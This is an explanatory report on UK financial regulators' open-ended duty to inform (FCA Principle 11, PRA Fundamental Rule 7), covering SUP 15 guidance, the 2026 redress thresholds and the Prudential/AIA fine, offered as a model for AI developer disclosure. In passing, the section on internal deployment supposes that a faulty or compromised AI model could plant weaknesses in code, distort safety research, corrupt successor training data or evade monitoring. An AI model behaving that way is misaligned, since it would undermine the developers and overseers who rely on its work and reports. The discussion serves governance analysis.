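# Open-ended duties to inform UK financial regulators as a model for AI developer disclosure

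## What is an open-ended duty to inform a regulator?

An open-ended duty to inform is a legal duty on a company to tell its regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, whether or not a rule names the matter in advance. Two UK regulators impose this kind of duty on financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, does so through Principle 11 of its Principles for Businesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, does so through Fundamental Rule 7. The two rules have almost the same wording, and banks must follow both.

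### The regulators and the firms they regulate

Until 2013 a single body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), did the work that the FCA and PRA now share. It began as the Securities and Investments Board and took its new name in October 1997. By then a series of scandals, culminating in the collapse of Barings Bank, had turned opinion against letting the industry regulate itself. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the FSA its main statutory powers, which took effect on 1 December 2001.

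The financial crisis ended the FSA. According to Central Banking's *UK enters new regulatory landscape*, its chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted in October 2007 that the FSA had not fully understood what tighter credit would do to Northern Rock, a bank that failed amid runs. The FSA closed on 1 April 2013 and two regulators took over, an arrangement the trade press called "twin peaks". Mortgage Solutions' *Twin peaks regulation takes over from FSA* (2013) reported that banks, insurers and large investment firms went to the PRA, part of the Bank of England, while the FCA took much of the rest and had sole charge of financial advisers, investment advisers and brokers.

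The FCA regulates far more firms than the PRA. The *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* (2026) lists 1,254 PRA firms, of which 686 take deposits or are major investment firms and 568 are insurers. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) states that the FCA regulates the conduct of around 35,500 firms. Fundamental Rule 7 binds every PRA firm. The FCA's Principles apply, in whole or in part, to every authorised firm, including those the PRA also supervises, and to some payment and electronic money companies. A small firm of financial advisers is therefore subject to Principle 11 but not to Fundamental Rule 7.

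### When the rules began

Principle 11 is the older rule by more than twelve years. The FSA's board made it on 21 June 2001 in the *Principles for Businesses Instrument 2001* (2001), and it took effect on 1 December 2001, according to the PRA's archive of the old rulebook. The approach was not new. According to a commentary published before the Principles took effect on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, their closest model was the Statements of Principle that investment firms already followed, and the same philosophy would apply largely unchanged to banks and long-term insurers.

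The PRA took over the FSA's text in 2013 and later replaced six inherited Principles with its own Fundamental Rules, which came into force on 19 June 2014 (PRA, 2014). Rule 7 derives from Principle 11, according to the accompanying policy statement (PRA, 2014). The draft rule had included the word "timely" to make explicit what the PRA thought firms already had to do. Some respondents pointed out that if only one regulator's rule contained the word, readers might conclude that firms could disclose more slowly to the other. The PRA dropped the word and noted that both regulators' principles already implied timely disclosure.

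### The two limbs

Principle 11, in the current text of the FCA's *PRIN 2 The Principles*, has two parts. A firm must "deal with its regulators in an open and cooperative way". It must also "disclose to the FCA appropriately anything relating to the firm" if it is something "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Rule 7 of the PRA's *Fundamental Rules* repeats the first part word for word, and its second part requires a firm to disclose to the PRA anything "of which the PRA would reasonably expect notice".

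The openness limb governs whether a firm, once in contact with a regulator, answers questions fully, produces documents and corrects false impressions. It also covers truthfulness. The PRA drafted a ninth Fundamental Rule against knowingly or recklessly giving it false information, but left the rule out, partly because Rule 7 and an existing criminal offence already covered such conduct. The limb applies to dealings with other regulators as well as the PRA, because the PRA defines "regulators" to include any other body with recognised jurisdiction over regulated activities, in the UK or abroad.

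The disclosure limb is the open-ended duty, which requires the firm to report matters without being asked. A firm can breach it despite answering every question candidly, if it keeps quiet about a problem that no official knew to ask about. The firm owes disclosure only to the FCA or the PRA, but the subject matter is very wide, including activities that need no licence, activities in other countries, and the activities of other companies in the same group. The duty applies to the company as a whole and can cover matters concerning internal systems that no customer has ever seen.

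The words "reasonably" and "appropriately" limit the disclosure limb. "Reasonably" ties the test to what the regulator could fairly expect to hear, so neither the firm's own opinion of what matters nor an official's curiosity settles the question. "Appropriately" allows the form and timing to fit the case. The FCA's *PRIN Sch 2 Notification requirements* is a table that lists what triggers each requirement and the time allowed. For Principle 11, the trigger event is simply the text of the duty again, and the time allowed is "Appropriate".

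These rules are vague but binding. A firm that breaches a Principle is liable to disciplinary sanctions, although the FCA's *PRIN 1.1 Application and purpose* requires the FCA to show that the firm was at fault in some way. Private individuals cannot sue for damages for breach of a Principle. A firm's readiness to abide by the Principles also counts when it applies for permission to do business, and a breach may call into question whether it is still fit to hold that permission.

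### How the duty differs from returns and lists

UK firms send their regulators a great deal of information under more ordinary rules, and the open-ended duty makes most sense beside them.

A periodic return is a report due on a fixed date, whatever has happened. For example, firms report to the FCA on the complaints they have received. They provide the same types of figures each time, so the FCA can compare one period with the last and one firm with another.

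A listed trigger is an event that a rule names in advance. For example, the FCA's supervision manual requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately if somebody presents a petition to wind the firm up. The firm does not have to judge whether the FCA would be interested. The PRA's definition of a "notification rule" covers notice of an event but excludes the regular submission of reports.

Both methods depend on the rule-maker having thought of the matter beforehand, because someone has to design the complaints form or write "petition" into the list. The open-ended duty covers matters the rule-maker did not anticipate. The FCA says its Principles apply in "new or unforeseen situations", and warns firms not to treat its more detailed rules as a complete account of what the Principles require.

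The UK regulators use all of these methods together, and the distinctions between them are not always clear. Some listed triggers are broad. For example, a firm must tell the FCA immediately about any matter that could significantly harm its reputation, which might be almost anything. The FCA also publishes examples of what it expects firms to disclose under Principle 11, such as a planned expansion large enough to change the firm's risks, but it offers them as guidance and says they are not comprehensive. A firm whose problem matches nothing on any list therefore still has to ask whether the regulator would expect to know about it.

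Under an open-ended duty, the firm has to judge what matters at the time, on the facts it has, and the regulator may later disagree. When a rule lists specific triggers instead, the rule-maker has made that judgement in advance. The law firm Simmons & Simmons tells clients in *Regulatory notifications* that whether the open-ended duty applies is "a matter of judgement".

The FCA can demand information, commission reports from outside experts, appoint investigators and apply for a warrant to enter premises. But it says in *SUP 2.1 Application and purpose* that it prefers to get what it needs through an open and cooperative relationship with firms, keeping those powers in reserve, and it cites Principle 11 as the rule it made for that purpose. A practical reason for relying on firms' judgement is that a power to demand documents is most useful to an official who already suspects that the documents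 exist.

### Why the comparison with AI arises

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use those models themselves, which is called internal deployment. It matters most when the models are used for AI research, such as writing code for training runs, generating training data, testing new models and running safety experiments. When AI systems design, train and test other AI systems, this is usually called automated AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples that developers have made public. OpenAI's research team used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Anthropic disclosed that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. A model used this way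 has access that a customer's copy lacks. According to the paper, a faulty or compromised model could plant weaknesses in code, distort safety research, or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Theft and rogue insiders are also risks.

Unlike a product on sale, which anyone can buy and test, a model used inside a company is visible only to the company and those it lets in. Much of what the public knows about such use comes from what developers choose to publish. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and some existing rules touch on internal use. But Charnock and colleagues examined California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and found that neither specifies what information developers should disclose about internal deployments.

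Even a better list of what AI developers should report could miss important developments, because nobody can predict them all. Charnock and colleagues propose a list that covers the capabilities of internal models, their uses, the safeguards around them and the company's governance of them. Developers would report, among other things, how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A government with this information would know far more than it does now, but the list reflects what seemed important in 2026. For example, it includes scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that measure skill at AI research and software engineering. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the most capable models may be nearing the top of such tests, after which the scores would become less and less informative. The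 list can be revised, but revision takes time, and someone outside the company must first learn that a question is missing. If a developer's researchers discover a new way for models to evade monitoring, or a new training method that makes last year's measurements meaningless, the list may not cover it. Since 2001, the UK's financial regulators have relied on a duty that does not require them to list every such development in advance.

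No published proposal appears to recommend Principle 11 or Fundamental Rule 7 by name for AI developers, so the UK duty serves here as an analogy. The nearest proposals each share part of it. *From Principles to Rules*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that regulators begin with high-level principles and close oversight, then move towards detailed rules over time. It acknowledges that high-level principles give companies less certainty than rules do and cost regulators more to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a case in 2025 for regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Brass and co-authors) sets out how developers could report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

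## How does a firm work out what its regulator would expect to hear?

A firm that has found a problem can consult Chapter 15 of the FCA's supervision manual (SUP 15), which contains rules on what firms must report and guidance on how to apply the open-ended duty in Principle 11. The FCA marks each provision R for a binding rule or G for guidance. The PRA has a parallel set of rules, the Notifications Part of its Rulebook.

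Suppose a bank has 2 million current account customers. During a test, its engineers discover that if the main data centre failed during month-end processing, the backup system would corrupt account records. About 900,000 customers would then lose access to their money for up to five days. The engineers estimate a 1 in 50 chance of this happening before a repair is ready in four months. No customer has lost anything so far, and nobody outside the bank knows about the problem.

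### Is the matter serious enough for immediate notice?

The bank should look first at SUP 15.3.1R, the rule on matters with a serious regulatory impact. The FCA requires a firm to notify it immediately of four kinds of matter:

- a failure to satisfy the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for holding permission to do business
- anything that could significantly harm the firm's reputation
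- anything that could affect the firm's ability to keep providing adequate services and could seriously harm a customer
- anything about the firm that could have serious financial consequences for the UK financial system or for other firms.

The rule applies if any of these "has occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future". The firm must report when it has information which "reasonably suggests" one of them, even if it is not certain. Rule 2.1 of the PRA's Notifications Part covers the same four categories and the same past, suspected and future events.

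The engineers' findings are this kind of information and fit the third category, even though every customer can still use their account today.

Read literally, though, the rule would cover a great deal, because it applies to any information suggesting that something may happen which could cause harm. Every large bank has some system that might conceivably fail, so a firm needs a way to decide which risks are worth reporting.

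### Weighing probability against severity

In SUP 15.3.3G, the FCA says that when an event may occur in the foreseeable future, the firm should consider how probable it is and how severe the outcome would be. The FCA accepts that both may be difficult to determine, but still expects firms to "consider properly all potential consequences of events".

This guidance has no scale for likelihood or severity and no formula for combining them. The natural reading is that the worse the outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before the firm reports it. Two careful firms could still disagree about what to report.

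Suppose the bank expects an outage to cost it £6 million in compensation. At a 1 in 50 chance, the average cost is £120,000, which is very little for a bank of this size. The bank should still report the defect, because the FCA asks how severe the outcome would be, not what it would cost the firm on average. Customers could go five days without money for food or rent, and compensation is a poor measure of that harm. An outage on this scale would be severe, and a 1 in 50 chance is not fanciful. If the same defect could only delay balance updates by ten minutes overnight, the bank probably would not need to report it under this rule, even if the delay were far more likely.

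The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes a firm that traced a surge in complaints to a system change that had temporarily locked customers out of their accounts. The firm decided that it did not need to do anything further to put matters right because the problem had caused no tangible harm, and the FCA presents this as good practice. That decision was about what the firm owed its customers. On the separate question of whether to tell the regulator, the document refers firms back to probability and severity.

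### Does it resemble the FCA's examples?

The firm should then turn to SUP 15.3.8G, where the FCA gives examples of what to disclose under Principle 11. Some are changes to the business, such as launching a new type of product, giving up a regulated activity or entering a material outsourcing arrangement. Others concern the firm's finances, such as a special dividend that would materially change its capital, or significant losses, including any not yet recognised in its accounts. The FCA also expects to hear of any significant failure in the firm's systems or controls, including those its auditor has reported. Many of the examples are plans rather than events, and the insurer Prudential disputed how clearly the duty applied to an early-stage plan.

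The bank's case resembles the example about systems and controls. The outage may never happen, but the backup has already failed its test, so the bank arguably has something to report now. It would still have to decide whether the failure is "significant".

A firm has a strong reason to report a problem that appears among the examples. But the examples follow the words "includes, but is not limited to", so the firm may also have to report a problem that isn't listed.

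The FCA offers its list as guidance, but the PRA makes much the same list binding on banks and insurers. Under the PRA's rule 2.3, a firm "must give the PRA notice of" the matters listed. If a bank enters into a material outsourcing arrangement without telling either regulator, the PRA can point to a breach of a specific rule, while the FCA would have to show that the silence breached Principle 11 itself. Fundamental Rule 7 still applies to whatever the PRA's list leaves out.

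SUP 15 also has rules on fraud, litigation, insolvency and breaches of other rules. A firm must report a significant breach of any rule, including a Principle. To judge significance, the firm looks at the potential losses to customers or to itself, how often the breach happened, what it implies about the firm's controls, and whether the firm was slow to find or fix it. A significant failure to disclose a problem under Principle 11 is therefore a reportable breach, and the firm must report it as well as the original problem.

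### When and how to tell the regulator

How much notice a firm should give under Principle 11 depends on the event. The FCA expects firms to raise relevant matters early, before making any "internal or external commitments". An internal commitment might be a board decision, and an external one might be a signed contract. Once a firm has committed itself, an objection from the FCA is harder to act on.

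Suppose the bank considers moving its month-end processing to an outside supplier. That would probably be a material outsourcing arrangement, so the bank should raise it with the FCA before the board approves it. But SUP 15.3.1R requires immediate notice of the defect, so the bank cannot wait to report it until it has chosen a solution.

A firm can give notice orally or in writing if it is reporting solely under Principle 11. The PRA allows the same for notices given solely under Fundamental Rule 7 or rule 2.3. Under most other notification rules, both regulators require a written notice in English, on the correct form and with the firm's reference number.

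The FCA asks for written notice under Principle 11 if the matter is complex or may require the FCA to act. A firm giving notice orally should speak directly to its usual supervisory contact, as a voicemail is unlikely to be appropriate in the FCA's view. The FCA holds the firm responsible for communicating the matter clearly.

Because the bank's notice falls under SUP 15.3.1R as well as Principle 11, the bank has to write to the FCA, and given the urgency it should telephone its supervisor first. PRA rule 2.1 also applies, so the bank has to notify the PRA in writing too.

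### Accuracy, and the offence of misleading the regulator

The open-ended test applies both to whether a firm should report and to what it puts in the report. Under SUP 15.6.1R, a firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information it gives the FCA is factually accurate and that any estimates are "fairly and properly based" after appropriate enquiries. The information must also be complete, meaning that it should include anything of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice.

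The bank would need a proper basis for its figure of 1 in 50. If the backup had failed a similar test the year before, a notice that omitted this would probably be incomplete. A firm that cannot get all the information should tell the FCA that the information it is providing is, or may be, limited. If the engineers later revise the chance to 1 in 10, the bank must tell the FCA immediately, explain why the earlier figure was wrong and supply the correct one. The PRA has the same rule on corrections.

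A firm also commits a criminal offence under section 398 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 if it knowingly or recklessly gives the FCA or PRA information that is false or misleading in a material respect when purporting to comply with a regulatory requirement. Section 400 allows the authorities to attribute a company's offence to one of its officers.

Section 398 concerns information that the firm has provided. The bank could be guilty of the offence if it told the FCA that its backup had passed every test when it knew that it had not. Saying nothing would breach SUP 15.3.1R and Principle 11, but it would not give the FCA any misleading information. The regulators would therefore deal with complete silence mainly through their own disciplinary powers.

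### What force do the Principles have?

A breach of a Principle is punishable in itself, so the FCA can discipline a firm under Principle 11 without proving that the firm also broke a more detailed rule. A firm cannot justify not telling the FCA about a problem simply by showing that the problem was not among the examples in SUP 15.3.8G.

In 2011, the High Court considered how principles relate to detailed rules, in a case that the British Bankers Association brought against the FSA. It was about payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. Banks had mis-sold this insurance on a huge scale, and the FSA had told firms to take the Principles into account when deciding whether customers deserved compensation. The banks objected that customers had no right to sue for a breach of the Principles, so the Principles could not create an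 obligation to compensate them. They also argued that the FSA could not use the Principles to add to the detailed rules it had already made about selling insurance.

Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge. He held that the Principles always apply, and that the detailed rules apply them to particular situations without replacing them.

The case was about the treatment of customers, so it did not decide what a firm must disclose under Principle 11. But the same reasoning makes it hard to argue that checking every trigger listed in SUP 15 is enough. The banks had a great deal of money at stake. The FCA later put total compensation for payment protection insurance at £38.3 billion, paid to 34.4 million consumers.

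### The figures added in June 2026

Payment protection insurance also helps to explain why the FCA has now attached figures to the open-ended duty. The FCA calls payment protection insurance a "mass redress event" (redress means compensation or another remedy for customers). In November 2024 the FCA asked for views on how to identify such events earlier. Most respondents wanted it to clarify SUP 15 rather than impose new reporting burdens. A few thought Principle 11 was sufficient as it stood, but most suggested adding thresholds.

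The FCA agreed that it should avoid new burdens where it could. But it was planning to collect complaints data every six months, and thought this might reveal an emerging problem too late. In July 2025 it proposed guidance on when it would clearly expect to hear from firms. The final guidance, in the FCA's *Redress Reforms Instrument 2026* (2026), took effect on 1 June 2026. It amended the FCA's existing guidance on Principle 11 but did not change the PRA's rules.

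Under the new guidance, a firm should notify the FCA of any circumstances that it considers meet one of five descriptions.

| What the firm considers may happen | How the FCA measures it |
|---|---|
| Harm to a large share of a product's customers | At least 40% of them |
| A significant total bill for redress | £10 million or more, or 50% of the firm's revenue from the product in its last financial year |
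| Redress that would damage the firm's capital or solvency | No figure |
| A comparatively high number of complaints | An increase since the last complaints return that, in the firm's opinion, points to a recurring or systemic problem |
| Substantial financial loss for two or more consumers | More than £10,000 for an individual consumer |

A firm only needs to meet one of these thresholds. The invented bank's fault could lock out 45% of its current account customers, so the bank meets the 40% threshold even though £6 million of redress is below the £10 million threshold.

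The FCA's examples of past events suggest why it did not rely on a single number. Payment protection insurance led to millions of payments, but they averaged only about £1,000. The British Steel Pension Scheme case involved only 1,870 people and £100 million, but they received about £53,000 each. A test based on the number of customers or total cost would be more likely to catch a case like payment protection insurance early, while a test based on individual losses would be more likely to catch one like British Steel early.

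### How firms responded

Firms broadly supported the guidance but disagreed about the figures. The banking trade body UK Finance reported in *Modernising the Redress System* (2025) that several members wanted to know whether the thresholds were indicative or mandatory. They thought firms should report only after confirming that the conditions were met, not when this was merely likely. They also objected to using a spike in complaints as a trigger, because claims companies can generate large numbers of complaints that turn out to be unfounded.

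Others worried that the figures were too high. Hopkins (2025), in *Response to Financial Conduct Authority and Financial Ombudsman Service Consultation Paper 25/22*, complained on behalf of the Building Societies Association that the FCA had given no reason for choosing 40% rather than 30% or lower. Many smaller firms feared that thresholds at this level would lead to late reports or none. The Transparency Task Force, a campaign group, supported clearer requirements in its *Response to CP25 22* (2025) and asked the FCA to strengthen them. Some consumer groups and public bodies suggested a fixed deadline, such as five business days.

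The FCA responded in *Modernising the Redress System* (2026). It kept the figures, explaining in general terms that they had to suit firms of many sizes without creating a disproportionate burden. It changed the complaints test so that an increase counts only if the firm thinks it may reveal a recurring or systemic problem. On timing, it moved in the opposite direction from UK Finance's request, replacing "likely to" with "may" in the test for the share of customers affected so that it would hear of problems as early as possible.

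The thresholds are only indicative. The FCA also told firms to use their judgement and report an issue below them if it might indicate a recurring or systemic problem that the FCA would want to know about. It warned that it could take supervisory or enforcement action if a firm failed to report something it clearly should have. A firm that exceeds a threshold and doesn't report would struggle to argue that the FCA had no reason to expect notice.

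### Does the list change the duty?

The FCA presents the changes as largely clarifications of what firms already had to do. It estimated that firms would spend £41.8 million in total, or about £879 each, on reading the wider package and checking their procedures against it. It left out the cost of new processes and training, reasoning that firms should already have been paying for these. *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification*, published by the trade publication GRIP, says instead that the changes expand the circumstances in which firms need to consider a Principle 11 notification.

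Both descriptions are partly right. The wording of Principle 11 has not changed, and a firm facing a £10 million redress bill would have found it hard to justify not telling the regulator in 2025. But a compliance officer can now check a number that did not exist before, and a firm may find that a problem it never thought of reporting meets one of the tests. Some firms will probably report more, which may add to the risk of over-notification.

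The June 2026 changes suggest that regulators tend to add lists to an open-ended duty over time, partly because firms ask for them. The FCA could write figures for redress because it had long experience of redress. It had much less evidence about kinds of failure that nobody had seen before, and the new guidance does not try to cover them.

A list can also weaken the duty if firms begin to treat it as complete, as the smaller firms feared would happen with high thresholds. The FCA's clearest statement that firms should report below the thresholds is in its policy statement. The new Handbook provisions do not repeat it, so their readers have to rely on the general words "includes, but is not limited to".

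The FCA expects to keep adjusting the guidance. It will use the notifications it receives to judge whether particular sectors need more guidance, and it will consider whether to extend the test for individual losses to customers such as small businesses. Firms' reports of problems not on the list may therefore help the FCA decide what to add.

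## Must a firm report a plan that may never go ahead?

Sometimes it must, even if the firm thinks the plan will probably fail. The FSA took this view in March 2013, when it fined two companies in the Prudential insurance group a total of £30 million for failing to tell it in time about a takeover that never happened. (The group has no connection with the Prudential Regulation Authority.) A UK regulator publishes its findings and the sanction in a final notice. Prudential disputed almost every step of the FSA's reasoning, so the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to The Prudential Assurance Company (PAC), a UK insurer in the group, contains a detailed argument about how early a firm must report a plan.

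### The bid for AIA

In 2009 the American insurer AIG needed money to repay the US government, which had supported it during the financial crisis. It planned to float its Asian business, AIA, on the stock market or sell it to another company. In December AIG's chief executive asked Tidjane Thiam, his counterpart at Prudential, whether Prudential would like to make an offer.

Prudential eventually offered $35.5 billion, including $20 billion in cash. To help pay for this, it planned to raise £14.5 billion through a rights issue, a sale of new shares to existing shareholders. This would have been the largest rights issue ever in the UK. Prudential's stock market value was only £15.2 billion at the end of February 2010.

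The parent company, Prudential plc, was negotiating the deal, but it was not an FSA-authorised firm, so Principle 11 did not apply to it. The principle did cover PAC, which had 7 million UK customers, and it takes into account what other companies in a group are doing. The deal might also have given PAC a new controlling company, which would have needed the FSA's consent. The FSA argued that PAC had to disclose the deal in any case, because the deal would transform the whole group's finances and risks.

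### February 2010

Prudential's directors met on 31 January to hear about the deal from Credit Suisse, the bank advising them. The next day the bank advised Prudential to approach the FSA by 3 February, but Prudential thought the deal was still too uncertain. Over the following weeks the planned date for telling the FSA kept changing.

| When the plan was made | Planned date for telling the FSA |
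|---|---|
| 1 February | 3 February |
| 3 February | 17 February |
| 8 February | 15 February |
| 23 February | 24 February, postponed at the same meeting to 26 February |
| 26 February | 1 March |

Under the first plan, the FSA would have had 12 days' notice before the public announcement. Under the last, it would have had one.

Meanwhile the bid was progressing. On 5 February Prudential gave AIG a non-binding proposal of $30–34 billion. On 11 February Thiam told the board that the US Treasury, which controlled 80% of AIG's shares, was much more supportive than before. An AIG committee that had been hostile to the bid had voted to keep negotiating, but it still supported a flotation, and the talks were moving more slowly than Prudential had expected.

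On 12 February Thiam and another director attended Prudential's annual strategy meeting with its FSA supervisors, who asked detailed questions about the group's plans for growth in Asia and for raising capital. The directors discussed Asia at length but did not mention AIA. By that day the negotiations had advanced far enough for Prudential to send AIG a proposal with a price of $35.5 billion.

At first, Prudential also planned to abandon the deal if the news got out and announce that there were no discussions. It understood that it would have to tell the FSA if it became willing to confirm the talks instead. On 17 February the board decided that it would confirm them if the news got out. By then Prudential's largest shareholder knew about the bid and supported it, but the FSA still did not know.

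Credit Suisse repeatedly asked Prudential for permission to approach the UK Listing Authority, the part of the FSA that oversaw companies on the stock market, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to Prudential plc. On 18 February it asked to make the approach without naming Prudential, and on 22 February it asked again, having had no answer. On 24 February it pressed to make an approach that named Prudential, and it regarded doing so as an immediate priority. Prudential did not allow any of these approaches.

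On the evening of Friday 26 February, Prudential realised that a leak was likely. The media reported a rumour of the deal the next morning, and Prudential told the FSA that afternoon.

### What difference did the delay make?

The Listing Authority had to decide over a weekend whether to suspend trading in Prudential's shares. A long suspension could have affected tens of thousands of investors, but letting people trade without enough information could have disrupted the market. Prudential's letter explaining how it might structure the deal arrived in the early hours of Sunday, and trading began on Monday morning.

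The FSA's supervisors had a slower and harder job. They had to judge whether the enlarged group would have enough capital, and whether it could use spare capital held in one country to meet needs in another. Prudential had planned to publish the prospectus for its rights issue on 5 May, but it could not satisfy the supervisors by then and published 13 days late. It then tried to reduce the price to $30.375 billion because it doubted that its shareholders would support the deal. AIG refused, and Prudential ended the deal on 3 June.

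The FSA accepted that the late notice had no effect on markets and that its own decisions in the time available were right, but it complained that they could easily have been wrong. It also blamed the late notice for the delay to the prospectus, which Prudential denied. The FSA's explanation is plausible, because it thought Prudential should have told it at least 16 days earlier. If the supervisors had started then, they might have finished by 5 May, but they might equally have run into the same capital problem sooner.

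### Fear of a leak

At the meeting on 31 January, Prudential's directors agreed that a leak was the main risk to the deal and that the FSA was one of several possible sources. They wanted to meet their obligations to the FSA while keeping the risk of a leak as low as possible. The FSA concluded that their fear of a leak had "materially influenced" when Prudential told it about the deal.

Prudential denied this. It said the risk of a leak had affected only whether to tell the FSA earlier than it had to. That distinction is fair in principle, since a firm can keep a secret until the duty to disclose arises. But it does not explain what happened after 17 February, when Prudential reached the point at which it had expected to tell the FSA.

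The FSA called the fear "unwarranted". The news leaked anyway, before Prudential had told the FSA anything. By then AIG, the US Treasury, Prudential's bankers and its two largest shareholders all knew. Credit Suisse had also offered a way to begin the conversation with the FSA without naming Prudential.

The fear is still rational, because every additional person who knows a secret adds some risk, and the firm bears most of the loss if it gets out. Confidentiality law can reduce that risk but cannot remove it. This is a problem for an open-ended duty because a firm has the strongest reason to keep quiet about its most valuable plans, which may be the ones its regulator most needs to know about. An AI developer with a valuable new training method would face the same temptation to keep quiet.

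### The two fines

The FSA fined PAC £16 million, about 1.5% of its net profit for 2010, for breaching Principle 11. It fined Prudential plc £14 million under Listing Principle 6, a rule for companies on the stock market, and publicly censured Thiam. The fines were meant mainly to deter. The FSA reasoned that a fine unrelated to the size of the deal would not matter to a group like Prudential.

Listing Principle 6 required a company to deal with the FSA "in an open and co-operative manner". It contained no separate duty to disclose whatever the regulator would reasonably expect to hear. Prudential argued that the rule therefore did not require companies to volunteer information. The FSA replied that a company cannot be open and cooperative without full and timely disclosure. It added that the Listing Authority depended on such disclosure because it did not supervise listed companies from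 day to day.

Prudential had the stronger argument on the wording. If openness already included a general duty to volunteer information, the disclosure limb of Principle 11 would add very little. The FSA said the extra words reflected its continuous contact with authorised firms, but this does not explain why those firms would need a more explicit duty than listed companies. Anyone drafting a similar duty for another industry would be wise to include an express duty to disclose.

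### Prudential's case on Principle 11, and the FSA's answers

**Could a firm have predicted the breach?** Prudential argued that Principle 11 was very broad and that a firm could be punished for breaking it. It relied on legal certainty, meaning that people should be able to tell in advance what the law requires, and on the principle against doubtful penalisation, under which an ambiguous penal rule should favour the accused. On this view, the FSA could punish PAC only if PAC could reasonably have predicted at the time that its silence would be a breach.

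The FSA answered that a rule can be broad and still be clear, and it saw no need to read this one narrowly. The test was objective, and required PAC to disclose appropriately anything it knew about that the FSA would reasonably expect to be told. The FSA thought PAC should have realised that a deal of this size called for disclosure.

**Did the guidance allow PAC to wait?** In its guidance on changes of control, the FSA told firms to discuss a prospective change "at the earliest opportunity" and, "as a minimum", before anyone entered into a formal agreement. In its general guidance on Principle 11, it asked firms to raise matters early, before making internal or external commitments. Prudential concluded from these passages together that the duty arose only when a firm was about to commit itself. It had always meant to tell the FSA before signing.

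The FSA replied that both passages only illustrated the duty. It accepted that the first set a minimum standard for changes of control, but did not decide whether PAC had met that standard. It said it did not need to, because the deal mattered for other reasons, such as its effect on the group's finances.

Prudential did not dispute that the FSA would expect to hear about the purchase of AIA at some stage, but it disagreed about when. It said that the FSA had nothing useful to do, apart from some convenient planning, until the deal was highly likely. It also said that AIG preferred a flotation until very late, and that the deal was no more than possible until after the leak. Thiam told investigators that he had regarded it as "highly unlikely, completely speculative" until 28 February.

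The FSA said likelihood was only one consideration, and the potential impact on the financial system was equally important. In its *Final Notice* (2013) to Thiam, the FSA said likelihood would matter at a very early stage, when a plan might be so speculative, or its terms so uncertain, that telling the regulator would serve no purpose. The FSA thought the AIA deal had passed that stage by 11 February, because Prudential could see by then that AIG was willing to look at its bid.

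PAC argued that an already scheduled strategy meeting with the FSA could not create a duty that did not otherwise exist. In its words, "it was not opportunity that was lacking; it was obligation". The FSA answered that what a firm has to disclose depends on the circumstances, which here included the meeting. Its supervisors held such meetings to understand the group's strategy, and had asked directly about matters to which the deal was highly relevant.

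Prudential also pointed out that it had bid for AIA in early 2009 and that the FSA had shown no concern about not being told. The FSA did not accept this argument, saying that Prudential had told it in 2009 that there had been no bid. The FSA said it learned the details only in December 2011, from Prudential's response to the investigation.

### What the FSA conceded

The FSA made three concessions that limit the duty. The first was that finding a breach would be wrong where its own guidance "provides or suggests" that the conduct is allowed. A firm that relies on such guidance therefore has some protection, but it must still show that the guidance covers its situation.

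It also accepted that a firm is liable only if it was at fault, meaning it should reasonably have realised that it had to disclose the matter. An objective test does not make a firm liable for every wrong guess about what a regulator would want to know.

The FSA accepted that neither company's breach was deliberate or reckless. Prudential had considered its obligations and reached the wrong answer. The FSA also found that Prudential plc knew it had to disclose the deal in good time, but that worry about a leak had affected its judgement about when. The most natural explanation is that Prudential knew it would have to tell the FSA but persuaded itself that it did not have to yet. If so, a firm can be fined £16 million for an honest mistake about timing.

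### Which side had the better argument?

The FSA rejected Prudential's test, at least on Principle 11, that a firm need only report a deal once it is highly likely. That test would have made early notice almost worthless in this case. By Prudential's own account, the deal was not likely until after the leak on 27 February. AIG's board agreed to it on 28 February and the companies signed on 1 March. If PAC had waited until the deal was highly likely to report it, the FSA would have had about two days to prepare for the largest rights issue in UK history.

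Prudential also had more warning from the existing guidance than it admitted. The guidance on weighing probability against severity dates from 2001 and appears in an archived rulebook chapter from April 2009, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Notifications to the FSA*. The FSA wrote it for matters with a serious regulatory impact and did not attach it to Principle 11, but it made considering likelihood alone hard to defend. The same chapter gives examples of what to disclose under Principle 11, including a "proposed" business expansion that could significantly affect a firm's risks. For some firms in groups, the examples extend to changes in capital that another group company "may be considering". That wording is hard to reconcile with a duty that arises only when a deal is highly likely.

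Prudential also could not easily claim that the more specific guidance was complete. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRIN 1 Introduction*, the rulebook in force in October 2009 stated that other rules and guidance did not cover everything the Principles required. In the payment protection insurance case, Mr Justice Ouseley would not treat a detailed rule as the full extent of a firm's obligations without clear wording to that effect, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. In *BBA abandons PPI judicial review*, the law firm RPC thought the ruling would alarm firms and that some of its consequences conflicted with legal certainty.

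Prudential's strongest argument rested on the phrase "as a minimum" in the FSA's guidance. A firm could reasonably read those words to mean that meeting the minimum is enough, and the FSA had conceded that firms may rely on its guidance. The FSA avoided the problem by relying on the deal's other effects. That was a legitimate answer for a deal of this size, but it would be less convincing if a change of control were the only effect.

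The FSA's choice of 11 February is also open to question. The news that day was mixed, and a careful firm might have waited for the next round of talks. The FSA used a later date, 17 February, for the breach of the listing rule. But the exact date matters less than it seems, because the strategy meeting took place on 12 February. Even if PAC did not have to volunteer the plan the day before, it could hardly be open with its supervisors at that meeting while leaving its largest Asian plan out of a long discussion about Asia.

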